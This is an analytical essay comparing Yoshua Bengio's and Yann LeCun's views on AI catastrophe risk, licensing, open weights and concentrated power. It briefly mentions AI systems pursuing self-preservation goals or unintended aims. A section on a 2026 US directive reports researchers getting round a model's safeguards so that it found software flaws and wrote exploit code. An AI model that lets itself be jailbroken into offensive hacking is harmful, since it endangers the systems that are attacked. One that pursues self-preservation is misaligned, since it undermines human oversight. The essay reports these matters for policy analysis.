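The need for restrictions to work everywhere is also a problem for Bengio. He proposed treaties, backed by advanced chips that would run only approved code, and conceded that the scheme could fail if training became far cheaper. It would also fail if thieves obtained the weights, because running or fine-tuning a finished model does not need the best chips. And if Chinese developers continue to publish models a few months behind the leaders, a licence that binds only Western companies delays attackers by those few months. That could be long enough to repair the software flaws that a new model finds, but not to prepare for a biological attack.

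## How much risk each accepts, and who must prove safety

Even if a licence for frontier AI worked as Bengio intends, it would slow research and keep useful systems from people who want them. Whether it is worth those harms depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it, and on how much a person will give up to avoid a small chance of one.

### The case for risk tolerance

Bengio seems to accept almost no risk. In his October 2026 letter to the staff of AI companies, he wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." In 2024 he asked for "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, and suggested finding the cure for cancer "a bit later" if the delay helps researchers control the risks. His low tolerance for risk would explain why he did not soften his policy positions as he grew more optimistic in 2026.

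LeCun talks about AI as an engineer talks about a machine that could kill people but seldom does. His claim that AI can be safer to build than jets fits this attitude, since people flew jets without a guarantee that they would never crash. He also thinks warnings do harm, and told Forlini that AI executives who say the technology could kill everyone are being "incredibly destructive", partly because they terrify the public. According to The Decoder, he thinks most people feel powerless when faced with such fears, and sometimes angry or depressed. He also believes that open research brings benefits sooner, so in his view delay harms people too.

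If this explanation is right, Bengio and LeCun would still disagree after agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. If both put it at 1%, Bengio would restrict AI, while LeCun would keep developing it and improve the engineering.

However, Bengio cannot mean his October sentence quite literally. It comes just after he says that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave speeches very similar to his, so it may partly sum up what all three said. A policy of zero risk would also forbid Scientist AI, since his own proof shows that a dangerous Predictor is unlikely, not impossible. In 2023 he told Time magazine, for its profile *Yoshua Bengio*, that he could not bring the risks to zero but reducing them "by a factor of 10" was worth doing. So he does weigh risk against other things, and the numbers he and LeCun have given show a little of how each does this.

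### The probabilities they have stated

In July 2023, Bengio told Australia's ABC News that his p(doom), the field's term for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, was around 20%. *P(Doom)*, a prediction-market page where people bet on the next number he will state, quotes him from that interview as saying that even a 0.1% chance would make him devote the rest of his life to prevention.

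He seems to have reached 20% by multiplying. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, an essay from the same year, asks readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that regulation stays as it is:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, somebody deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, somebody instructs one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims people did not intend.
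- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

where the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. In the interview he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a chance above 50% that AI or people would turn it against humanity, and about a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. If the middle figure is 80%, the product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%.

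Most of his later warnings, including most of those from 2026, describe what could happen without giving a probability. For example, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports him saying in October 2025 that competing companies could bring extinction closer by building machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

The probability of AI catastrophe usually attributed to LeCun, below 0.01%, is second-hand. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* attributed it to him in April 2024. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, records his view as "less likely than an asteroid" in its *List of p(doom) values*, so the percentage may be someone's attempt to put a number on that remark.

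LeCun's other statements don't include a probability. In 2023 he told the BBC that talk of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous", as Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports, and the next year he told the Wall Street Journal it was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported his view that any estimate is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison allows for a far higher probability than his asteroid comparison does.

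The two men's figures may not measure the same thing. In his FAQ, Bengio counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic, along with mass death, while LeCun is usually asked about extinction or an AI takeover. The figures are also uncertain. Hinton, who has given 10–20% himself, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is guessing, and Bengio wrote in 2024 that experts' estimates are not enough on their own to drive policy. But Bengio's 20% is at least 2,000 times LeCun's supposed figure, and different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

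In Bengio's formula, if A has a probability of 50% and B or C has a probability of 80%, the risk falls below 0.01% only if existing defences work more than 99.97% of the time. LeCun would probably reject the earlier steps, because he expects advanced systems to obey their constraints. That would make C less likely, but B needs only one malicious person with access, and LeCun himself has put human-level AI within ten years.

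### When a restriction is worth its cost

The effect of these numbers on policy depends on three quantities. Let r be the amount by which a restriction cuts the probability of catastrophe, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of restricting. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability should restrict if

r × L > C

In this illustration, C is 1, L is 1,000, and the restriction removes a tenth of whatever risk there is. The catastrophe is therefore a thousand times as bad as the restriction, like the deaths of all 8 billion people compared with 8 million deaths from delayed medicines.

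| Chance of catastrophe | Cut in probability (r) | Gain (r × L) | Cost (C) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | Restrict |
| 1% | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | Break-even |
| 0.01% | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1 | Do not restrict |

Every row assumes the same values, so two equally cautious people can disagree about the restriction if the one who wants it believes the 10% figure and the one who opposes it believes 0.01%. Bengio's own example also depends on the size of the risk. He argued in 2024 that medical breakthroughs that quickly doubled life expectancy would be worth little if they came with a risk of everyone dying. Many people would refuse that offer at a risk of one in five but might accept it at one in 10,000.

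Values alone can still reverse a verdict if they differ enough. At 0.01%, the restriction becomes worthwhile only if L is more than 100 times larger. Someone who counts all the people who would otherwise have been born in later centuries could multiply L by far more than that. At 10%, the restriction stops being worthwhile only if C is more than 10 times larger, and someone who thinks restrictions would wreck democracy could set C that high.

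But such differences explain little of the disagreement, because the men's reported probabilities are so far apart. At 20%, this restriction is worthwhile only if L is more than 50 times C. At 0.01%, L must be more than 100,000 times C. Bengio and LeCun would therefore give governments opposite advice even if they agreed on any ratio between those two. They would also disagree about a more effective restriction. According to the FAQ, cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. With C and L as in the table, the gain would be about 100 at 10%, but about 0.1 at 0.01%, which is still less than C.

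This argument depends on a percentage that LeCun may never have stated. His comparison with nuclear war supports it less well, because a person who put the chance of a nuclear holocaust at 10% could call 1% "a lot less likely", and 1% is the break-even point in the table. If LeCun's estimate is roughly 1%, a modest difference in values could decide the matter.

Bengio's remark about 0.1% is the best clue to his values. At that risk, the restriction in the table has a benefit of only 0.1, so he would favour it only if he thought a catastrophe was more than 10,000 times as bad as the restriction. But he was talking about how he would spend his own life, and people often make sacrifices that they would not impose on everyone else.

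LeCun counts public fear as a harm, but it does not fit easily into C, because warnings frighten people whether or not a restriction follows, and a restriction that people trusted might calm them. Fear counts against restricting only if governments will not act until the public is scared, and LeCun appears to think they won't. Muffett's *It's nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism* reproduces a post in which LeCun sets out "The Doomer's Delusion", where people believe AI will probably kill everyone, conclude that open-source AI must be banned, and then scare the public and its representatives. LeCun is objecting to his opponents' estimate of the probability, not to their tolerance of risk.

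### Precaution and the burden of proof

Bengio's main argument is meant for cases where nobody has a reliable probability. He wrote in 2024 that decision theory, applied to uncertainty with stakes this high, leads to the precautionary principle. He added that if all countries could coordinate perfectly, they could avoid any experiment with a "non-trivial risk" of producing an AI that nobody controls. In the FAQ he also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". When a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks people should work them out before dismissing it.

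A government that cannot decide between the two men can apply this reasoning to the same illustrative figures. If it considers a 10% risk and a 0.01% risk equally likely, the average is about 5%, so the restriction gains about 5 and loses 1. The government should then restrict AI, even though it thinks the low figure is just as likely to be right. It should leave AI alone only if it is more than 90% confident in the low figure. Bengio recommends this kind of averaging in the FAQ, and in his 2023 essay on psychology he described humility as giving weight to every view consistent with facts and logic, including those one rejects.

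This gives a reason beyond temperament for his demand for "very strong evidence". When missing a real danger does far more harm than a false alarm, the person who says there is no danger should meet the higher standard of proof. The case for his demand is weaker when the stakes are lower. If L were 50 instead of 1,000, even a government certain of the 10% risk would gain only 0.5 from restricting and should not do it.

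Bengio therefore puts the burden of proof on developers. The only systems the FAQ would restrict access to are superhuman ones that are "not demonstrably safe", and in his speech to the Security Council he demanded proof for training too. LeCun's policy puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict research or the release of weights, and he thinks they have not met it. Both standards are hard to meet, because the dispute is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. According to Axios, Bengio's own International AI Safety Report found in 2026 that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. No developer could at present prove that a superhuman system is safe, and a critic may not be able to demonstrate the danger until it is too late.

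LeCun's comparison with jets does little to support his position here. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. People board jets because the risk is tiny and the makers have had to show that it is. The comparison suits someone who thinks AI's risk is already tiny or that ordinary standards would make it so. It gives no reason to accept more risk from AI than from aircraft, which LeCun doesn't ask people to do.

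The FAQ addresses a better objection from aviation, that rules for superhuman AI are premature because nobody could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio replies that a technology with over 100 million users is well past that stage. He adds that licensing, audits and reporting requirements suit any dangerous technology, and that governments already control biological agents under rules that do not depend on the exact pathogen. This answer is fair for reporting and audits, but a licence that requires proof of safety would still need tests that do not exist yet.

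Precaution can also count against restricting AI. If limits on AI could do grave and lasting harm, for instance by concentrating power, then uncertainty about that harm is a reason against imposing them. Bengio responds to a version of this objection in the FAQ, where an objector fears that panic about extinction could produce a surveillance state. He agrees that people must work hard to prevent that. A government that faces two grave dangers cannot tell from the precautionary principle alone which deserves more caution, so it still has to estimate how likely and how bad each one is.

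On open weights, though, the principle favours Bengio in one respect. A government that restricts a model this year can allow its release next year when it knows more, but nobody can withdraw published weights. This is a reason to wait even when r × L is slightly less than C. LeCun could answer that delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if patients die waiting for a cure, and that governments are often slow to lift restrictions.

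### Pascal's wager

Critics compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because heaven and hell make the stakes infinite, and an infinite stake outweighs any finite cost, however small the probability. Similarly, if extinction is an infinite loss, r × L exceeds any finite C whenever r is above zero. The rule would then require almost any sacrifice to avert almost any imaginable threat, which suggests that the argument is flawed.

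Bengio answered in 2024 that the probabilities are not tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He also said that nobody needs to treat the loss as infinite, because many lesser outcomes would be bad enough. The illustrative figures support his argument. At 5%, with L at 1,000, the restriction gains 5 and loses 1, which makes it ordinary risk management, much like buying insurance.

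His answer is effective against a critic who accepts a probability of something like 5%, but much less so against one who puts it near zero, because that critic disputes the number on which the answer depends. At 0.01%, L has to be a hundred times larger for the restriction to be worthwhile, and at one in a million it has to be ten thousand times larger. The lower the probability, the more the case for restriction depends on assuming an enormous loss, and the better the comparison with Pascal fits.

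Another difficulty with very small probabilities is that restrictions have unlikely consequences too. At a risk of 0.01%, the restriction in the table lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If it also created a 1-in-50,000 chance of something equally bad, such as permanent tyranny, it would make the world more dangerous however large L was. Nobody can estimate such small chances well enough to say which is larger.

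To persuade LeCun, Bengio therefore has to give him a reason to think extinction is more likely, because stressing how terrible it would be won't move him. The survey may be a weak reason. LeCun told Forlini that adherents of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, suffer from "paranoia" when they work in AI laboratories. But Bengio points out that the survey's 5% figure came from AI researchers in general, not safety specialists, so paranoia does not obviously explain it.

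### Values inside technical judgements

Some philosophers of science think the rule r × L > C does not cleanly separate the work of scientists, who supply the probabilities, from that of citizens, who decide how much they care about the loss and the cost.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people need more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

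Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices scientists make earlier in their work, such as how to classify unclear data. She discussed studies of the pollutant dioxin in which experts looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as tumours will miss fewer real cancers but raise more false alarms.

LeCun's claim that today's models give criminals little help has the same problem. In a hypothetical trial, 20 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure with a chatbot's help, and another 20 attempt it without. Nine succeed with the chatbot and five without. A gap of that size would turn up fairly often by chance even if the chatbot were useless. A scientist who mainly wants to avoid false alarms will report no proven effect, while one who mainly wants to avoid missing a danger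 will report that the chatbot may nearly double the success rate. Both reports are accurate, but they would give a minister very different impressions of the risk.

In his 2023 essay, Bengio illustrates the point with the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10%. As Szilard recalled, Fermi thought it was conservative to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio credits Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, with observing that caution means different things in scientific inquiry and in decision-making. Fermi was wary of claiming something that might be false, whereas Szilard wanted to prepare in case the danger was real. Szilard's precautions included asking other physicists not to publish their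 results, so the disagreement, like Bengio and LeCun's, was partly about openness.

LeCun often sounds like Fermi. Park reports that in Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction. Bengio had already answered such remarks in the 2023 essay, noting that nuclear power and spaceflight were also science fiction until people achieved them. Some of their apparent technical disagreement may come from different views on whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. LeCun may wait for strong evidence before calling a danger real, as a careful experimenter would, while Bengio may call it real earlier because he is thinking about what governments should do.

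But inductive risk probably cannot explain the whole gap. It most influences yes-or-no statements, such as "current models are safe to release". A scientist who reports a probability leaves more of the decision to others. Rudner anticipated this objection and rightly answered that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis on imperfect evidence. Still, it is hard to see how a dislike of false alarms could turn an honest estimate of 20% into one below 0.01%. Unlike Fermi and Szilard, who could disagree about what to do with a 10% chance without disputing the figure, Bengio and LeCun dispute the probability itself, so their opposite advice is poor evidence about which of them would accept the greater risk.

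## Whom each trusts with powerful AI

In the figures used so far, the harm from restricting AI meant losses such as delayed medicines. LeCun's main complaint is instead that restrictions would leave a few companies and governments in control of what everybody else can learn and build. Bengio fears the same few companies and governments, but he wants public institutions strong enough to overrule them.

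If this disagreement about power is the source of the split, it explains two positions that technical beliefs explain badly. LeCun defends the release of language models even though he says nobody can guarantee how they behave, which makes sense if he mainly wants to free people from the companies that own the alternatives. Bengio kept asking for licences after he grew more optimistic about controlling AI, perhaps because he also worries about who will control it.

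By 2023, both men were warning that AI could concentrate power in a few hands. The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward* describes a public exchange in which LeCun told Bengio, Hinton and Russell that the real disaster would be a few corporations taking control of AI. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote. Bengio warned in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (September 2023) that a few people in control of superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history, and that this would contradict the principle of democracy.

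### LeCun's argument from the free press

LeCun's argument has six steps:

1. People will get most of their information through AI assistants.
2. Every assistant is biased, since somebody chose what it learned from and which answers to encourage.
3. If a few companies own the assistants, their biases will shape culture and politics everywhere.
4. People therefore need many assistants, as they need many newspapers.
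5. Most countries cannot train a first-rate model alone, so there will be many assistants only if people can adapt open models.
6. Limits on open models therefore endanger democracy, and this danger is greater than the misuse they would prevent.

Bengio would probably accept the first three. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo he co-wrote, warns that countries that depend on foreign AI will also import the values its makers built into it.

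LeCun's forecast makes the fourth and fifth steps harder to satisfy. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) summarises an interview in which he predicted that two or three foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, would dominate the market, and that one or two of them would be open. Most of the world's assistants would then be versions of the same few models. His argument therefore depends on adaptation changing a model quite deeply, because otherwise the assistants would be less varied than they seem.

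LeCun often makes his case by comparing AI with the printing press. In Paris in June 2026, according to TechCentral.ie, he said that printing made people smarter by letting everyone read the Bible and by spreading knowledge. The comparison is good on one point, because people who can license knowledge are tempted to abuse that power. England licensed printing until 1695, and its censors used the system against dissent.

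But some AI models can break into computers, which no book can do, so a government may have a reason to restrict them that has nothing to do with what people read. The comparison also blurs the difference between owning a press and owning a book. An open model is more like a book that readers may alter and reprint. The data centres that train new models are more like presses, but only a few firms own them, whereas plenty of printers could afford a press.

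### Project Tapestry

LeCun recognises this problem. On the website for Project Tapestry, he writes that "open weights alone do not make pretraining participatory", and that most of the world downloads the result while almost nobody shapes the process (AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026)). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. LeCun is chief science adviser to the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition that promotes open AI. According to Belshaw's transcript, he told the UN in June that he had tried to get Meta's leadership to play a large part in such a project, but that this "didn't quite fly".

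Tapestry is meant to let many institutions train one model without handing over their data. It works in a cycle:

1. All partners start from the same base model. At first this will be an existing open model, until the project has enough computing power to train its own.
2. Each partner trains its copy further on its own data and its own computers.
3. The partner sends back the changes in the model's weights, and the data stays at home.
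4. The project's maintainers review the changes and merge them into the base.
5. Every partner receives the improved base, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose one of the model's weights starts at 0.50. Training in India moves it to 0.56, and training in Australia moves it to 0.52. The simplest way to merge them is to take the average, 0.54. Both countries' data has influenced the model without either country showing the other any documents. Any partner can also make and keep its own version of the base model, tuned to its languages and laws.

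The engineers call one of their aims "anti-capture". Christopher Nguyễn, who helped organise the project's first workshop, said that partners should not have things "yanked" from them because somebody changed their business model or strategy (AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026)). A partner that already holds the base model can carry on without the others. But somebody still has to decide which changes to merge, so even LeCun's open project needs an institution that people trust.

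The first results came out on 1 September 2026. Four sites, run by organisations in three countries, trained shared models without moving any data. When the engineers halved the number of merges but kept total training the same, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first, and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Unequal hardware, which the project is meant to make up for, therefore limited how much the partners learned from each other.

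Another result bears directly on LeCun's fifth step. After the team continued training a model on material from a particular culture, its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. This is one early experiment, and the next stage of the project is supposed to work on the problem. If the result holds up, though, a country could download a foreign model, train it on national literature, and get an assistant that gives survey answers similar to those of local people but otherwise behaves much as it did before.

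The AI Alliance plans to have a small base model by the end of 2026. It plans to attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 or later, but only if it has enough computing power, data and money by then.

### Bengio's public institutions

In 2024 Bengio argued that training costs are rising so fast that very few organisations will be able to train the most advanced systems, which will give those few "immense power". Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run of 2025 cost about $480 million and project a cost of $6.6 billion for 2028. They warn that such projections are unreliable, but even a far lower figure would exclude nearly every university and most countries.

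Bengio wants public institutions to hold that power in check. He has proposed that governments could make AI companies seat independent scientists, civil society groups and representatives of other countries on their boards. Trusted researchers could inspect the companies' code under technical controls that stop them from taking it away. Elected governments would decide when a model is too dangerous to publish. Bengio says he finds the question of publication painful because it means asking whether freely shared knowledge is always good. He asks readers whether they would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus.

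The fourth proposal, from Bengio's 2023 article, is a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Their single mission would be to build AI that can defend humanity against rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the money and negotiate the terms together so that none could dictate the research. The rules would forbid the laboratories from seeking military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share results with one another and keep sensitive ones from everyone else, but pass on safe applications, for instance in medicine. An umbrella organisation, linked to a body such as the UN, would set standards.

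Bengio wants several laboratories so that there is no single point of failure. If one of the democracies collapsed, or one laboratory accidentally built a rogue AI, the others would have systems at least as capable. This is close to the argument that good AIs will defeat bad ones, which he rejects when people use it to defend open models. He can reply that a few well-guarded laboratories are less likely to produce bad AIs than millions of strangers, but his own objection about biological weapons still applies.

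A 2025 memo by Abecassis and colleagues proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their computing power, data and researchers to build frontier models together. Unlike Bengio's 2023 article, it presents stronger economies and armed forces as benefits of membership. Bengio was one of 29 authors and may not endorse every line. But a laboratory meant to help its members compete would face some of the pressure he had wanted to keep out.

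Under the memo's plan, members decide whether to license their models, run them centrally or release them openly. LeCun's and Bengio's plans for institutions therefore overlap a good deal. Both want countries outside the two AI superpowers to train models together, and such a project can publish its work. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) describes an international coalition that pooled computing power for Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland. The two men's plans diverge when a joint model becomes dangerous enough that somebody must decide whether to publish it.

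### What a download gives, and what it doesn't

Open weights give people some independence. A firm or ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its maker does later, without exposing its data to the maker. It can also fall back on the model if a closed supplier raises its prices. Abecassis and colleagues accept that adopting open models reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, but deny that it ends that dependence. One reason they give is that licences can restrict use (Meta's bars most military applications of Llama). Another is that security agencies will probably press developers to stop publishing once open models become dangerous.

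Downloading models does much less to reduce gaps in computing power. The memo measures each country's supply in equivalents of the H100, a leading AI chip. In October 2025 the United States had about 1,079,000, China 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies 79,000 between them. If everyone downloaded the same model and used all these chips to run it, the United States could run about 14 copies for every copy in the other six countries combined. This gap matters little for a newspaper-like assistant that answers questions, but a great deal if, as Bengio expects, companies use huge numbers of copies to do research.

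The trend is also discouraging for LeCun. According to Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 66* (2026), the European Union's share of the world's AI computing power fell from 12% at the start of 2023 to less than 5% in April 2026. Meta was publishing Llama models for much of that time. Open weights did not stop computing power from concentrating, though Europe's share might have fallen further without them.

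Funding is as much a problem for Bengio's coalition as for Tapestry. Brookings reports that five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and that no coalition of middle-sized countries can match this. In the Aventine newsletter, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubts that such countries could pay for a joint project without fighting over who controls it. Bengio acknowledged the difficulty but thought they should try, if only to "flex the muscle of joint governance".

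### The Fable and Mythos directive

In June 2026 a US government order gave both men a case to argue about. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of cyber-defence partners. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department had sent it.

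The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in showing that the problem was minor. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

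The government restored access to Mythos for some American organisations on 26 June and revoked the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It lifted the directive after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. One commitment gives government testers early access to new models. Bove (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

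While the ban was in force, LeCun said in Paris, "They want to keep control, but there has to be a limit to that." According to TechCentral.ie, he thought the ban used AI as a tool of power but expected it to have little effect in the end. The site also reported that he saw the closed nature of American models as the basic flaw.

He was right about why the ban worked. One letter to one company cut off users worldwide on the same day. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter would not have affected the copies people already had. But Anthropic could also repair the safeguard for every user only because it alone ran the model. A company that releases its weights gives up the power to fix or withdraw every copy. Users would have been better off with open weights that month if the flaw was as trivial as Anthropic's tests suggest. But if Amazon's researchers had unlocked the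 full hacking ability of Mythos, the world would have been safer with a model that somebody could switch off.

The directive was very different from the licence Bengio proposes. It restricted access by nationality rather than by what people might do, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital could not. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts. On this view, the affair supports a proper licensing law, because without one officials can act simply by sending a letter.

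But a state would still have to run the licence, and many leading laboratories are American. The US Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). A licence would have made the company's products depend on a government that already distrusted it. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and policymakers privately fear the United States is not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. Bengio's answer that elected governments should draw the line is incomplete, because the US government is itself elected. He gave a better answer in 2023, when he argued that no single democracy should control the most advanced AI in case its own politics go wrong.

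### Could large firms capture a licence?

Bengio himself wrote in 2023 that licences and limits on open release could harm democracy, because the few laboratories allowed to work on the most dangerous systems might have "dangerously excessive power". LeCun has given much the same warning, and Bengio proposed his network of laboratories partly to address this danger.

A licence can favour large firms even if nobody intends it to, because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a firm's size. Before Anthropic released Fable, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, and the company and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. Unlike a company of that size, a university laboratory can't absorb the expense.

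The firms that already dominate the market may also write the standards. After the directive, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic also promises to begin deploying fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, and it wants governments to turn rules like these into law. Nobody can fix published copies of a model, so a law with that requirement would forbid the open release of any model it covered, even if it didn't mention open weights.

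LeCun could fairly call that regulatory capture, and Bengio could fairly call it an accurate description of why open weights are dangerous. This part of their political argument depends on the technical question of how much harm a jailbroken model can do.

Bengio's other safeguards would help only in some cases. Outsiders on Anthropic's board might restrain the company, but they could not have stopped the Commerce Department. Researchers with access to the code could expose a danger but might lack the power to act on it. His international network would protect people from a single government by letting a small group keep important discoveries secret, and LeCun would be unlikely to consider that an improvement.

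### Adding power to the example

In the earlier example, a restriction brought a gain of 10 and a loss of 1 when the chance of catastrophe was 10%. Now suppose the restriction also adds a 2% chance that a few companies or a government get power that nobody can take back, and that this would be half as bad as the catastrophe, a loss of 500. This adds 0.02 × 500 = 10 to the restriction's expected loss, bringing it to 11. The restriction is no longer worthwhile, even though beliefs about what AI can do and whether people can control it haven't changed.

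More generally, if q is the change in the chance of lasting concentrated power and M is the loss it would bring, a government should restrict only if

gain > C + q × M

| Change in the chance of concentrated power (q) | Loss if it happens (M) | Total cost | Verdict if the gain is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2% | 500 | 11 | Do not restrict |
| +2% | 300 | 7 | Restrict |
| +1% | 500 | 6 | Restrict |
| −1% | 500 | −4 | Restrict |

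M is a value judgement about how bad it would be to live under such power. q is a prediction about how a restriction would change what companies and officials do. It can be negative, because power may also concentrate if governments do nothing. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the high fixed cost of training already pushes the market towards a few companies. A licence that forced those companies to share control might leave the world freer than having no licence.

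Bengio and LeCun seem to be fairly close on M. Bengio has mentioned the loss of freedom and democracy alongside everyone dying, and LeCun treats corporate control of AI as the real catastrophe. They differ mainly over q. LeCun expects firms to bend the rules to their advantage and states to use the rules for control, while he expects competition and open software to weaken monopolies. He points out that in the 1990s anyone starting an internet service had to buy proprietary machines and software from companies like Sun Microsystems, and that within a few years open-source software on ordinary hardware had completely replaced those products. Bengio expects markets to concentrate power, and hopes that well-designed institutions can spread it. Neither forecast is about how AI works, so AI experts have no special authority on either.

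The two men may also differ in a way that M and q don't capture. In June 2026 LeCun said that "no single company or country should determine who can build on" AI (AI Alliance). In September Bengio told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". LeCun is asking for the freedom to build without permission, while Bengio is asking for a share in decisions that would bind everyone. If a fair international vote banned the release of some model, Bengio could accept the result as democratic. LeCun would probably see it as a majority taking away a basic freedom, as if it had voted to close the printing presses.

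Even so, the political argument may not decide either man's position. With the figures above, adding a loss of 10 for concentrated power changes whether restricting AI is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 11%. At Bengio's 20%, the gain from restricting AI is 20, so he could accept a 2% risk of lasting concentrated power and still favor restriction, but a 4% risk would raise the total loss to 21 and change his answer. At the figure below 0.01% that others attribute to LeCun, the gain is at most 0.01, and he would oppose restriction even if he had no fear of concentrated power. His politics would matter more if his real estimate were nearer 1%, which his comparison with nuclear war allows.

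The argument about power matters most to a government that is unsure whether to believe Bengio or LeCun. A government that gave equal weight to a 10% risk and a 0.01% risk would gain about 5 from the restriction. That was enough to justify it when the loss from restricting AI was 1, but it isn't when the loss is 11.

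## Employers, funders and companies: do interests explain the positions?

A government that cannot choose between Bengio and LeCun on their arguments may start to ask who pays them. If either man holds his position because of his employer or funders, the reasons he gives do little to explain it. His interests could also have a weaker effect, making him more confident than the evidence justifies in a position he would hold anyway.

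### What LeCun's companies gain

Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, so it could give Llama away without losing much income. OpenAI sells access to its models, and a good free model limits what it can charge. Outside developers also improved Llama and built on it at no cost to Meta. A licence for frontier models would have threatened this strategy, since Meta would have had to show that Llama was safe even after users removed its safeguards. LeCun worked for a company that came to have good commercial reasons to want the same policy he did.

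His own company has given him a larger personal stake. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and was worth $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). If LeCun owned 5% of it after the raise, for example, his shares would be worth about $227 million on paper.

Nvidia, one of LeCun's investors, sells the chips that AI models run on and gains whenever more firms run their own models. It is also campaigning for the policy he supports. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

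AMI's interests are more mixed than Meta's were. A young company can gain from open research, because it can build on other people's results and hire scientists who want to publish. But once AMI has a model that customers will pay for, publishing the weights would give rivals its product. Meta had less to lose from publishing weights because it made its money from other products.

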